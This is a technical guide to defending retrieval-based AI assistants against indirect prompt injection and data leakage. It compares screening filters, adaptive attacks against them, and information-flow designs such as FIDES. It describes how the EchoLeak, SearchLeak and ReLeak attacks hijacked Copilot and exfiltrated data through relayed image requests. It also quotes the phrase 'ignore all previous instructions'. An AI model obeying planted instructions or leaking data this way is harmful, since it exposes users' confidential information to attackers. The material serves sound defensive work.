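On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the assistant, an attack that presents its instruction as an important message succeeded 42.2% of the time without the filter and 0.2% with it. When there was no attack, the assistant completed 81.4% of its tasks without the filter and 79.4% with it. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of about 1,000 cases in which planted text tries to trigger a harmful tool call, the filter reduced the simplest attack's success rate from 34.4% to 2.0%. The filter's estimated delay was less than 0.6 seconds per task.

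### Keeping only what the task needs

Another approach is to pass on only the text the task needs, without trying to detect attacks. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) do this for agents that call tools in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*. Before each call, the model outputs a description of the data the call should return, including its format and limits. For a date, the format might be YYYY-MM-DD. The model then extracts only that data from the result, and the rest never reaches the agent.

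An email that the user wants summarised can't be reduced to a few fields. For long text like this, Yu and colleagues add a second check. They give the text to a model and see whether it tries to call a tool. If it does, they have the model remove the words that triggered the call.

On AgentDojo, the two steps together cut the success rate of the important-message attack on Qwen3-32B from 29.8% to 0.1%, but the share of tasks the model completed when there was no attack fell from 83.5% to 45.4%. Task completion also fell considerably for the other two models tested. Much of the decline came from the second check, which wrongly flagged ordinary data as a trigger. When only extraction was used and the extracting model could see the whole conversation, Qwen3-32B still completed 72.2% of tasks, and attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on average.

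Extraction suits short fields such as dates and invoice numbers, but it can't verify that a value is true. Yu and colleagues give the example of a planted email address that directs a payment to the attacker. The outsider's false account number would get through in the same way.

MINE, which Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, designed for question answering, selects whole sentences. It splits the retrieved text into spans of at least 50 characters, embeds each one, and looks for the set of spans with the highest value of:

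−½ log(1 − sim²) − α × variance

Here sim is the cosine similarity between the question and the average of the chosen spans. The first term estimates mutual information, or how closely the spans and the question are related. It rises steeply with similarity, from 0.14 at a similarity of 0.5 to 0.51 at 0.8. The variance measures how far the spans lie from their average, so a sentence on an unrelated subject counts against the set. The weight α is 0.4. Trying every set would take too long, so MINE gives each span a weight, adjusts all the weights together over 20 steps, and keeps the spans with the highest weights, 5 from a short text or 40 from a long one.

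On 694 questions with short texts, MINE cut the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 70B from 70.5% to 0.6%. When the same texts were stretched to about 4,000 words, it cut the rate from 75.5% to 0.4%. Accuracy on clean short texts fell from 92.5% to 92.2%. The variance term improves the defense, since selecting spans only by their similarity to the question let 7.6% of attacks through.

MINE relies on the planted text being off the subject, like an advert for shoes in a passage about architecture. The forged notice gives bank details to someone asking for bank details, so MINE would probably keep it. The test questions also had short answers found in one place. Summarising a contract requires many passages that differ from one another, and MINE would discard some of them.

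| Screen | Test | Attack success | Tasks or answers correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataFilter | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 42.2% → 0.2% | 81.4% → 79.4% |
| Tool-result parsing, both steps | AgentDojo, Qwen3-32B | 29.8% → 0.1% | 83.5% → 45.4% |
| MINE | Short texts, Llama 3.1 70B | 70.5% → 0.6% | 92.5% → 92.2% |

The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures without a screen may not apply to current models. DataFilter is the best general choice of the three, but extraction suits sources that hold simple records.

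### An off-the-shelf classifier as a retrieval filter

Many builders will first try a ready-made classifier such as Prompt-Guard, which is small, free and easy to install. Published results for it vary widely. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, ran it on 5,000 injected and 5,000 clean texts. It missed 1.2% of the injected texts and wrongly flagged 69.9% of the clean ones. A retrieval filter with that false-positive rate would discard most of the firm's documents.

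Wang, Chen and colleagues found that, on InjecAgent, Prompt-Guard 2 cut the success rate of attacks that told the model to ignore all previous instructions from 38.6% to 0.1%. When the planted text left out that phrase, the success rate fell only from 34.4% to 33.8%. The classifier seems to detect the stock wording of an attack more than the attack itself. Li and colleagues' results on HotpotQA are consistent with this. Screening text at storage reduced the success rate of an attack that ordered GPT-5.2 to refuse from 87.7% to zero, but their attack without an instruction still succeeded 76% of the time.

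Long texts weaken the classifier further. In *AgentWatcher*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in long government reports that a model had to summarise. The attacks succeeded 89% of the time with no defence and 83% with Prompt-Guard. A pipeline should therefore screen chunks one at a time, before joining them into a context. In the same study's AgentDojo tests, Prompt-Guard cut the share of tasks completed from 73% to 40% when there was no attack.

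The tests used different versions, thresholds and texts, so none of these figures predicts what would happen at the example firm. The firm could measure its rate of false removals in an afternoon by running a few hundred of its own emails through the classifier before deploying it.

### What the screen removes when attacks are rare

Suppose one stored item in 10,000 is hostile, and a screen catches 80% of hostile items and wrongly removes 0.6% of clean ones, about what SearchInject achieved. In a million items:

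- hostile items removed: 100 × 0.8 = 80
- clean items removed: 999,900 × 0.006 ≈ 5,999
- hostile share of everything removed: 80 / 6,079 ≈ 1.3%

A person reviewing the removed items would see about 75 harmless ones for each hostile one. Releasing every item unread would be right almost 99% of the time, and many reviewers would be tempted to do so after a few days. The screening also leaves 20 hostile items in the index, where nobody is looking for them.

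| Situation | Hostile items | Caught | Clean items removed | Hostile share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| A tenth as many false removals | 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 0.06% | 12% |
| A source that attracts more attacks | 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 0.6% | 12% |
| Prompt-Guard, as Zhong, Miao and colleagues measured it | 1 in 10,000 | 98.8% | 69.9% | 0.01% |

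Catching more attacks would barely help reviewers, because even a screen that caught all 100 hostile items would raise the hostile share of removed items to only 1.6%. Reducing false removals would help far more, as would screening only the sources that outsiders can write to. The travel policy has one author, so screening it would produce almost only false alarms.

Human review is also much easier when chunks are screened at storage. Screening the example firm's 50,000 chunks would remove about 304, 4 of them hostile, and a reviewer spending two minutes on each could check them all in about ten hours. At retrieval, 1,000 questions a day with ten chunks each would produce about 60 false removals a day. Removal at that stage has to be automatic because users would have their answers before anyone reviewed the removed chunks.

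Zhou and colleagues warn that a low average rate of false removals can hide one publisher whose pages the screen repeatedly removes. At the example firm, this might be a supplier whose invoices are full of phrases such as "please confirm by return". Refilling the list can't replace the only chunk that contains the answer, so the assistant should tell the clerk that it withheld something from the results the clerk is allowed to read.

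### Attackers who adapt to the screen

Nearly all the results so far come from attacks written without knowledge of the screen they would face. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, tailoring the attacks to each defence's design. Most of the defences had reported attack success near zero, but most failed more than 90% of the time against the tailored attacks.

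In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly writes planted text, tries it on the defended system, scores the result, and uses the score to improve the text. Against the detectors, the program also received the detector's verdict and confidence. It beat Prompt-Guard, Google's Model Armor and a detector from the company Protect AI more than 90% of the time. PIGuard did best, but the program still beat it 71% of the time. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem.

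Many of the successful injections looked like routine office procedure, presenting the attacker's task as a step that company policy required before the user's task could proceed. A detector strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of real company policy.

DataFilter's designers first attacked it with text telling the filter to pass the injected instruction through as clean data, and at most 1% of these attempts succeeded. They then ran an automated attack of the kind that Nasr and colleagues used, which succeeded 83% of the time on AgentDojo. That was still the lowest rate among the defences compared. The attack succeeded 94% of the time against Prompt-Guard and 100% of the time with no defence. The earlier figure of 0.2% therefore greatly understates how vulnerable DataFilter is to this kind of attack.

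Phan and colleagues tested MINE against an attacker who knew its method and settings, and who planted two passages on the subject of the question. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on short texts and 23.2% on long ones, where accuracy also fell to 65.1%. These results are far better than those for the detectors, but the attacks weren't comparable. Phan and colleagues designed one attack in advance and didn't use a program to keep improving it, so a more persistent attacker would probably succeed more often. Zhou and colleagues ran no adaptive attack on SearchInject.

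This test may be harsher than the attacks the example firm faces, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power and, in some tests, the detector's score. An outsider who emails the firm's mailbox gets no score and may never learn whether the message got through, especially if the firm never tells senders that its screen rejected a message. However, an attacker can download a public filter such as Prompt-Guard or DataFilter and test messages against it for as long as necessary. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 people, some of whom had little information or feedback. On a selected set of cases, the contestants collectively beat every defence, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The ReLeak attacks on Copilot also got past Microsoft's defences.

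### Whether an imperfect screen is worth having

People usually defend screens by arguing that they make attacks harder, even when they can't stop a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They call detectors limited but useful, because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks. A screen will probably catch a well-known attack phrase pasted into an email, and a firm that gets email from many strangers may receive a good number of these.

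Screening may add little to an attacker's effort, because emails cost almost nothing to send and the attacker can keep trying. If a screen misses 20% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n different messages gets through is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 67% for five messages and 89% for ten. An attacker who finds wording that beats a popular filter can also reuse it against every firm that runs the same filter, so the work of finding it is spread over many targets.

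Repeated attempts give the firm a chance to notice an attack. The screen would catch eight of ten messages on average. One flagged email among 75 false alarms means little, but several from the same new sender in a week are worth investigating. The firm will notice this pattern only if it groups the flagged items by sender and somebody looks at them.

To justify the claim about attackers' effort and expense, a study would have to measure them. It could report how many attempts, how much money and how much skill a successful attack takes with and without the screen, and compare the difference with what the attacker stands to gain. None of the evaluations above does this. Nasr and colleagues chose to ask whether each defence could be broken and left the expense of breaking it to later work.

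A firm can at least work out whether the screen is worthwhile for its own use. With the figures from the base-rate example, the screen removes 75 clean items for each hostile one, so it is worthwhile if stopping one hostile item is worth more than the 75 clean items lost plus the cost of running the screen. The mailbox easily meets this condition, because a single forged bank account could cost the firm a large payment. If attackers adapt until the screen catches only 10%, the ratio becomes 600 to 1, which might still be acceptable for supplier payments but not for general correspondence.

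The calculation fails if the screen makes people careless elsewhere. A firm that connects the mailbox to an assistant with permission to send emails or change supplier records, on the grounds that a filter blocks 99.8% of attacks, is relying on a test in which the attackers weren't trying to beat the filter.

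## Limiting what a successful injection can reach

Suppose a new version of the forged notice gets past the screen, this time with an instruction to find the firm's salaries and send them to the outsider. The finance director asks why a delivery is late, the search returns the notice from the shared mailbox, and the model follows the instruction.

This can happen even when every access control works correctly. The login is genuine, and the director may read both the mailbox and the payroll, so the permission filter lets both through. The filter checks the rights of the person who asked the question, but the injected instruction came from someone else. The assistant is again a confused deputy, this time misusing the director's rights.

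An engineer's session couldn't reach payroll. But once the firm approves all six sources, the director's session can reach 15,000 chunks, and the attacker's email lies within the same search scope as the salaries. The formula for effective access lacks a term for whoever wrote the text in the context:

reach = effective access ∩ rights of every outsider whose text is in the context

Under a strict reading, one supplier's email would end the session's access to every internal document. Practical designs apply looser versions.

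### Three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot

Security researchers published three sets of such attacks on Copilot between June 2025 and December 2026.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot that began with an email, which could come from any address. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so Microsoft's injection classifier let it through. It also covered many everyday office topics, so that one of its chunks would match whatever the user asked. The attacker could then take anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any emails, files or Teams messages that Copilot had fetched.

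Copilot's answer included an image whose web address contained the stolen text, and the user's browser requested the image automatically. The page's content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images, excluded the attacker's site but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch the address on the browser's behalf. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates Microsoft's fix to May 2025, before the public disclosure on June 11. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

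Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack in which the instruction arrived in a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot's enterprise search page ran the query in the link as a prompt, so one click was enough. The attack could reach whatever the user could open, including email, calendar entries and indexed files. The demonstration stole an email's subject line, which can contain a login code. Copilot neutralised images in its answers, but only after it had finished writing. By then the browser had already sent the request, which Bing relayed.

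Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that the company found no evidence of malicious use. Varonis had already used the same kind of link against the personal version of Copilot, which Microsoft patched in January 2026. No retrieved document contained the instruction, so screening retrieved text would not have caught it.

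The team behind EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, returned to Copilot with the ReLeak attacks, which Simonovich (2026) disclosed in *ReLeak*. These again began with an unopened email, and Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) describes the target as confidential information from internal emails. Faisal lists three ways out:

- An image address carried the data, with Bing as the relay. Microsoft patched this on November 15, 2026.
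- Copilot saved a document containing a link loaded with the data, and Microsoft's background processing sent the data out when it accessed the file. Microsoft patched this on November 11.
- Copilot's code interpreter sent the data straight to an outside server, although its sandbox was supposed to have no network access. Microsoft patched this on September 17.

Cato knows of no real use of any of them. It nevertheless concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

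### Which retrieval controls would have helped

The entries in this table are analysis and not test results.

| Control | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep outside email out of the search | Yes | No | Yes |
| Search only what the task needs | Sometimes | Hardly | Sometimes |
| Search outsiders' text and internal files separately | Yes, for internal files | No | Yes, if internal emails count as internal files |

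Excluding outside email would have kept the hostile messages away from Copilot in both email attacks. Ravia writes that no administrator's setting could have prevented EchoLeak, and Microsoft did not preview a setting that excludes external email until a year later. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that restricting outside messages may make Copilot miss relevant information.

Narrowing the scope for each task helps when the task doesn't involve email, but a question about recent emails covers both the hostile message and the confidential ones. In SearchLeak the attacker wrote the question, so a scope that a model derived from it would have fit the attacker's task. A scope that the user's question can't change would still have limited what the attack could reach. The Next Web similarly notes that having Copilot index less content would reduce what a future flaw could reach.

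The case for separate searches rests on Ravia's principle that an email from outside the organisation should have no way to draw on data from inside it. Reddy and Gujral likewise argue that a hard separation could have blocked EchoLeak. One method they suggest is to put tags around outside text and tell the model never to follow commands inside them, but this adds another rule to the prompt and doesn't enforce that separation.

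Fully separating outside email from internal files requires two model calls. One reads only the mailbox, the other reads only internal files, and the application shows the clerk both answers side by side. A hostile email can corrupt the first answer, but it can't leak internal text because that call doesn't receive any. It can still leak other outsiders' emails if the search returned any.

None of the three controls would have stopped SearchLeak, because all three trust the user's question. The fix belongs in the search page, which could put the link's text in the search box and wait for the user to press Enter.

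### Closing collections during a session

Side-by-side answers are awkward in a conversation where each question builds on the last. The server can instead keep one context and close collections as the conversation goes on. At the example firm, it would work like this:

1. The finance director asks why a delivery is late.
2. The server searches the mailbox and, before the model sees the results, records that the session contains outsiders' text.
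3. One of the chunks is the forged notice, and the hijacked model asks to search payroll.
4. The server has removed the confidential collections from the session's list, so it refuses.
5. The director later asks a genuine question about payroll. The server refuses that too, and the assistant suggests a new chat, which starts with an empty context.

The server knows which collections to treat as outsiders' text from the write column of the source table.

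The rule also has to work in reverse. If the director asks about payroll first, the salaries are already in the context when the email arrives, and closing payroll at that point protects only the rest of it. A session that contains confidential text should therefore lose access to the mailbox:

```
function allowed_now(session):
    names = allowed(session.user, session.task)
    if session.has_outsiders_text:
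        names = names − CONFIDENTIAL
    if session.has_confidential_text:
        names = names − WRITTEN_BY_OUTSIDERS
    return names
```

The server must also refuse any single request that names one collection of each kind. Otherwise the hostile email and the internal files could arrive together, as they could in EchoLeak. The two records last as long as the conversation, because the model's own answers may repeat an instruction or a salary. Any summary of the chat that the application saves for later use needs the same marks.

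The amount of protection depends on which sources the firm counts as confidential. The table shows how many chunks a session can search after reading the mailbox, assuming a general chat box and all six sources in use.

| User | Before reading the mailbox | After, if only high-sensitivity sources close | After, if medium-sensitivity sources close too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 31,000 | 31,000 | 5,000 |
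| Finance clerk | 13,000 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Finance director | 15,000 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Head of legal | 14,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Closing only payroll and contracts doesn't reduce what an injection can reach when the user is an engineer or clerk, because those employees can't read these sources anyway. Closing the medium-sensitivity sources as well leaves the travel policy and the mailbox's 4,900 chunks. Those chunks include other suppliers' and customers' messages, which the attacker has no right to see. The firm could also limit each session to messages from one outside company.

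The rule doesn't work for contracts, because they are confidential and outsiders wrote much of their text. One contract search would set both records and block the next search. A workable exception lets the session continue within a single folder. If the other side's lawyers plant an instruction in a draft, it can at most send them a contract they already have. This holds only if the firm's private notes on the deal are in a different collection.

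The strict rule's main drawback is that some ordinary questions need both kinds of text. To explain a late delivery, the clerk may need both the supplier's email and the supplier records, but the rule allows only one. Before switching the rule on, the firm can estimate the loss by counting the past conversations that used both. The rule should still block payroll and contracts, since few questions combine them with the mailbox. For the supplier records, a design that lets the assistant use an email without reading it would be more useful.

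### Labels that follow the text

Information-flow control is an older idea in computer security that makes this possible. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to AI agents in a system called FIDES. Every piece of data carries two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the model writes something, the software assumes that everything in the context influenced it. For a text z based on x and y:

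- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
- z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted

An answer may therefore go only to people who may read everything behind it, as with a summary of two contracts.

Before the agent uses a tool, ordinary code checks the labels against two rules:

1. The agent may take a consequential action only if trusted text alone led to it.
2. The agent may send data only to people who may read it.

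Costa and colleagues note that the second rule doesn't prevent a hijack on its own, but it limits the effect. *Flowsh* (2026), which describes a command shell for agents, reviews the same two rules. If an action has to satisfy only one of them, the agent can send data to someone who isn't on the list of readers, but only when no attacker could have influenced the decision.

FIDES restricts sending and acting, but it doesn't normally count a search as either. A firm could get the narrowing described above by treating a search of a confidential collection as a consequential action. It should also change the default that treats replies to the user as harmless, because EchoLeak got data out through a reply. Costa and colleagues say that the check can cover replies too, and any assistant whose chat window loads images needs that.

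With labels alone, one email in the context makes everything after it untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and giving the main model only the variable's name. The main model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the email. To get information from the email, it queries a quarantined second model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format.

For the late delivery, the main model would have the quarantined model extract the order number, as digits only, from the supplier's latest email, and would pass the result to the supplier records search. The quarantined model would then write the explanation for the clerk. A hostile email could supply the wrong order number or corrupt the explanation, but it couldn't make the main model search payroll.

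FIDES lets a policy relax the rules for very short answers, since an attacker can influence a yes-or-no answer by only one bit. That can still lead to a costly mistake, for instance if the question is whether an invoice is genuine.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) also keeps untrusted text in variables. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) states that CaMeL's plan can't depend on anything the tools return. FIDES is more flexible because its main model can open a variable and accept tighter restrictions afterwards.

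Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES. Its main model receives the labels and rules, so it can take them into account when planning. It can also prompt the user to endorse an untrusted item, which the system then treats as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of ten separate actions. At the example firm, however, a clerk might well endorse the forged notice because it looks like routine business. The approval screen would have to show the text as the model receives it, including anything in white type. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of that screen to future work.

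### How much usefulness these designs lose

On the AgentDojo benchmark, FIDES stopped every attack when its rules were on. With the rules off, practical attacks succeeded against every design, including FIDES, so hiding text in variables isn't enough by itself.

Kolluri and colleagues say that designs such as FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but they consider the usual comparison unfair because it compares a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected one that may do anything without asking. Real products often ask the user to approve consequential actions, so they also counted approvals. The table gives their results with OpenAI's o3-mini.

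| Design | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, approval for every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels only | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

With unlimited approvals, adding labels alone cut the number of requests the user had to answer by a third without reducing the number of tasks completed. With another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals. These counts assume that people approve only harmless actions, but Kolluri and colleagues themselves warn that frequent requests lead people to approve without looking.

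Their argument is convincing for agents that send messages or move money. It is weaker for an assistant that only searches and answers, because its users don't approve anything today and would see every new refusal as a loss. The 30% figure doesn't apply to such an assistant, since many AgentDojo tasks end in an action such as a payment. A firm would have to measure the loss on its own questions.

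Isolating untrusted text doesn't hinder tasks that can be done without reading it. On WASP, a benchmark in which an agent comments on or upvotes posts on simulated websites, planted instructions diverted an unprotected agent in 15 to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent and needed no approvals. An agent can upvote a post without reading it, but most questions to a retrieval pipeline require some model to read the text. The quarantined model can read it when the steps are predictable, but is less useful when each search depends on the results of the previous one.

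The strongest assumption in these designs is that the user's own message is trustworthy. SearchLeak's instruction arrived as the user's message, so it would have passed the first rule. The second rule would have caught it, as long as the check covered image requests and treated Bing as a route to the public. PRUDENTIA accepts either rule for sending data, but a firm should require both for confidential collections.

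Labels are also only as accurate as the source table. If an engineer uploads a supplier's PDF to the engineering documents, the system will label it trusted. FIDES tracks only data that moves directly, so an attacker who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something from its choices.

### Blocking the ways out

Retrieval controls limit the text that a hijacked model has to steal. Whether the attacker receives it depends on the rest of the application.

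In all three cases, data could leave through an image request that one of Microsoft's own services relayed. A list of approved sites therefore protects little when a site on it will fetch an address that someone else supplies. Varonis recommends reviewing such lists for sites that do this. It also recommends cleaning the answer as the browser displays it, because SearchLeak got past a check that ran at the end.

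A firm that builds its own assistant can avoid most of these problems by showing answers as plain text, with no images or links to outside sites. It can cite sources by document ID, which the application turns into internal links. The assistant in the running example also does not need to send email, create files or run code. If the firm later adds a code interpreter, that interpreter should run on a machine with no route to the internet. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) points out that Copilot's documented block on outbound traffic did not hold. Faisal concludes from Copilot's history that every new feature needs its own check for ways to send data out, since image display, file creation and code execution each opened a new one.

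None of these measures stops the original forged notice, which works without sending any data out because the clerk pays the false account. To prevent that, the assistant still has to answer questions about bank details from the supplier records alone.

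## Testing and monitoring the controls

A fault in these controls rarely causes an error message. If an edit drops the permission filter, the assistant keeps answering, and an engineer who receives a salary figure may not report it. The firm therefore has to look for leaks, first in a test copy with the same code and policies as the live pipeline, and then in the live pipeline itself.

### A matrix of users and documents

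The first test compares what each user gets with what that user should get. The tester picks a document from each source and a user of each kind, and the source's owner fills in the expected answer:

| Document | Engineer | Finance clerk | Finance director | New lawyer | Head of legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel policy | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Mailbox message | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
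| Engineering design | Permit | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Supplier record | Deny | Permit | Permit | Deny | Deny |
| Payroll page | Deny | Deny | Permit | Deny | Deny |
| Contract in the lawyer's folder | Deny | Deny | Deny | Permit | Permit |
| Contract in another folder | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Permit |
| Office-move file | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |

If the builder copied the answers from the index, the test would show only that the index agrees with itself.

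The tester logs in as each user and asks a question that the document answers. The question has to belong to a task that needs the document's source. Otherwise, the system could refuse because the task's list of collections excludes that source, and the tester would miss a broken filter.

The 17 requests that should be allowed matter as much as the 23 that should be denied, because a pipeline that returned nothing would pass a test made only of denials. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) describes two sets of defences that both cut successful attacks to zero, although one also blocked every legitimate action. Arceo and Narsing tested their framework on a 48-case matrix, and it decided every case correctly.

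Awkward cases need rows too, such as someone in two departments, a file shared by link, a summary of two contracts, and a document with no list of readers. Liu and colleagues tested the last case with 12.5% of the permission labels missing. 12.5% of the forbidden documents got past the filter when the pipeline let unlabelled documents through, and none did when it withheld them. Withholding them reduced the quality of ordinary answers only slightly. Wrong labels also let 12.5% through, and no default setting prevents that.

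A program can check for wrong access labels without running test questions through the pipeline. It compares the permitted readers stored with each of the 50,000 chunks against the live permissions at the source. For five test users, that takes 250,000 comparisons.

### Marked documents

A marked document is a planted fake that no ordinary user is allowed to retrieve. Security teams have long used such decoys. *PHANTOM* (2026) explains that a decoy has no legitimate use, so any access to it signals a violation. It also warns that skilled attackers recognise generic decoys. The example firm could plant a payroll page for an invented employee, in the usual format, with an odd salary and a random code.

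*ContextLeak* (2025) builds its markers from 64 random hexadecimal digits, rare word fragments or false statements. A random code is best for automatic checks, because a program can search for it and no other document will contain it. But a model that paraphrases the page may leave the code out, so the tester should also look for the page's invented name and salary.

The page also has to rank high enough for the search to return it. The tester therefore gives one test account permission to read the page and asks the same questions from that account. If the test account doesn't get the page either, the engineer's empty result doesn't show that the access control works.

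### Calling the search directly

Tests that go only through the assistant miss some leaks, because the model may receive the payroll page and not mention it. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* therefore scores the assembled context, whereas most privacy benchmarks for such systems score the model's output or its usefulness. The tester should send each question straight to the search service under the user's login and record every chunk returned. The tester should then send the same question through the assistant and check the context, the answer and the cache for markers.

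Direct calls can also include requests that the assistant would never send:

- a search with no user token;
- a search that names a collection outside the user's list;
- a request for a chunk by its ID.

The server should refuse all three.

### Timing a revocation

To measure how long a revocation takes to work, the tester gives a test lawyer's account access to a folder that contains a marked contract, confirms that a search returns the contract, and removes the access. The tester then repeats the search every ten seconds until it no longer returns the contract. Removing the account from a group and deleting the contract need separate runs, because these changes reach the pipeline by different routes. The tester also checks whether an old conversation or a cached answer still reveals the contract.

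A confirmation message in the administrator's console is not enough to show that a control works. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) studies whether marking a record invalid stops the store from returning it, a question it finds missing from earlier work.

*Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) measures separately how long queries keep returning an item and how long the database takes to delete it. Until every copy is gone, restoring a snapshot could bring the contract back. Keeping a record of each revocation for as long as any copy exists, and applying it during every restore, prevents this. The tester can check that the record is applied by restoring last week's backup in the test copy and searching for the deleted marker.

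The harm also depends on how many searches can run during the delay. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) contrasts credentials that expire after a set time with those that expire after a set number of operations. A lawyer might ask three questions in five minutes, while an agent making two searches a second would make 600. A credential limited to 20 searches would stop the agent after ten seconds.

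### Trying what each service account should not do

The tester borrows each identity in turn and attempts actions outside its job:

| Identity | Actions to attempt |
|---|---|
| Search role for the supplier records | Search payroll, add a document, list all collections |
| Ingestion | Search, insert text directly, delete a collection |
| Model | Search, read the stored files |
| Assistant's server | Borrow the administration role |
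| Any old API key | Search anything |

Each attempt should end in an access-denied error. A "not found" error doesn't show that the policy works, because the request may have failed before the cloud checked the policy. The tester should also run one permitted action under each identity to confirm that the credentials work. The tester should try deletions only on an empty collection created for the test, since a faulty policy would let them succeed.

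### Planting harmless instructions

To test the content screen, the tester sends emails to the mailbox containing harmless instructions that are easy to recognise, such as ending the answer with an invented word. Some emails should tell the model to search payroll, to check whether the server closes the confidential collections in time.

The tester has to decide in advance what counts as a hijack and should allow for unclear cases. Zhou and colleagues left 48 of their 1,248 judgements unresolved because some planted tasks were too vague for anyone to tell whether the model had carried them out.

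### The measures and what they leave out

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-tenant leakage rate | Probes that return at least one forbidden chunk | All probes for another tenant's text |
| Exposure | Attacks whose hostile chunk reaches the context | All attacks |
| Hijack rate | Attacks whose instruction the model carries out | All attacks |
| False removal rate | Clean chunks that the screen removes | All clean chunks it checks |
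| Recall for permitted users | Relevant, permitted chunks that the search returns | All relevant chunks the user may read |
| Time to revocation | Time from the change until no route returns the text | – |

The choice of denominator can greatly change the reported rate. Arceo and Narsing also report an authorisation violation rate, the share of all calls that return unauthorised data. If 10 of 1,000 calls are cross-tenant probes, and all 10 leak but no other call does, the leakage rate among the probes is 100% and the violation rate is 1%.

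"Leakage" can also refer to different events in different papers. Arceo and Narsing count a leak when the search returns a forbidden chunk. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) uses "cross-tenant leakage rate" for how often the system discloses information across tenants, so a chunk that the model received but never mentioned might not count as a leak.

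Liu and colleagues found this problem throughout the research. They sorted 118 studies of RAG defences by endpoint, meaning the event that the main result measures:

| Endpoint | Studies |
|---|---|
| Protected wording in the answer | 8 |
| Names and other personal identifiers in the answer | 6 |
| Source text rebuilt by another route, such as from vectors | 7 |
| A mathematical privacy bound or a shift in likelihood | 6 |
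| Blocking of unauthorised retrieval or answers | 26 |
| Detecting that someone has used a collection | 18 |
| Integrity, including poisoning, injection and attribution | 47 |

Only the 21 studies in the first three rows measure whether protected content leaks. The largest group measures integrity, and a system could get a perfect integrity score while quoting private files to any user. The type of defence a study tests does not reliably indicate what the study measures. For example, studies of defences that rewrite the retrieved text cover six of the seven endpoints.

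A firm can approve a weak defence if it chooses the wrong measure. The output filter that Liu and colleagues tested stopped long verbatim copying, but an attacker eventually recovered nearly half of the hidden facts. After one question, the attacker had only 3.3% of them, so a tester who stopped there, or who measured only copying, would have approved the filter.

Of the 118 studies, 108 report that their defence improved protection. But 51 allowed the attacker only one query, and only 11 let the attacker adapt to the system's replies. Liu and colleagues had serious concerns about 72 of the 118 for giving results with no measure of uncertainty.

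### What a run of zero leaks can show

If a pipeline leaks on a fraction p of independent probes, the chance of seeing no leaks in n probes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, faced the same problem with small drug trials in which nobody suffers a side effect. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

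upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 probes, 3/n is a good approximation.

| Independent probes with no leaks | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

Arceo and Narsing's 300 clean cross-tenant probes are therefore consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 1%, and their 90 clean injection probes with a true injection success rate of up to about 3.3%. If staff ask 50 questions a day that match another department's text, a 1% leak rate would mean about one leak every two days.

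These limits assume that the probes are independent, but they seldom are. Three departments make only six pairings of a user with another department's text, so 300 probes test each pairing about 50 times. Zhou and colleagues had a similar overlap, so they treated their 1,200 results per search method as a sample of 300, one for each question. For keyword search, this gave a cautious 95% interval of 63 to 94 percentage points for the fall in exposure. If the firm found no leaks in 1,200 results that overlapped in this way and counted each one as independent, it would report an upper limit of 0.25% when the evidence supports only 1%.

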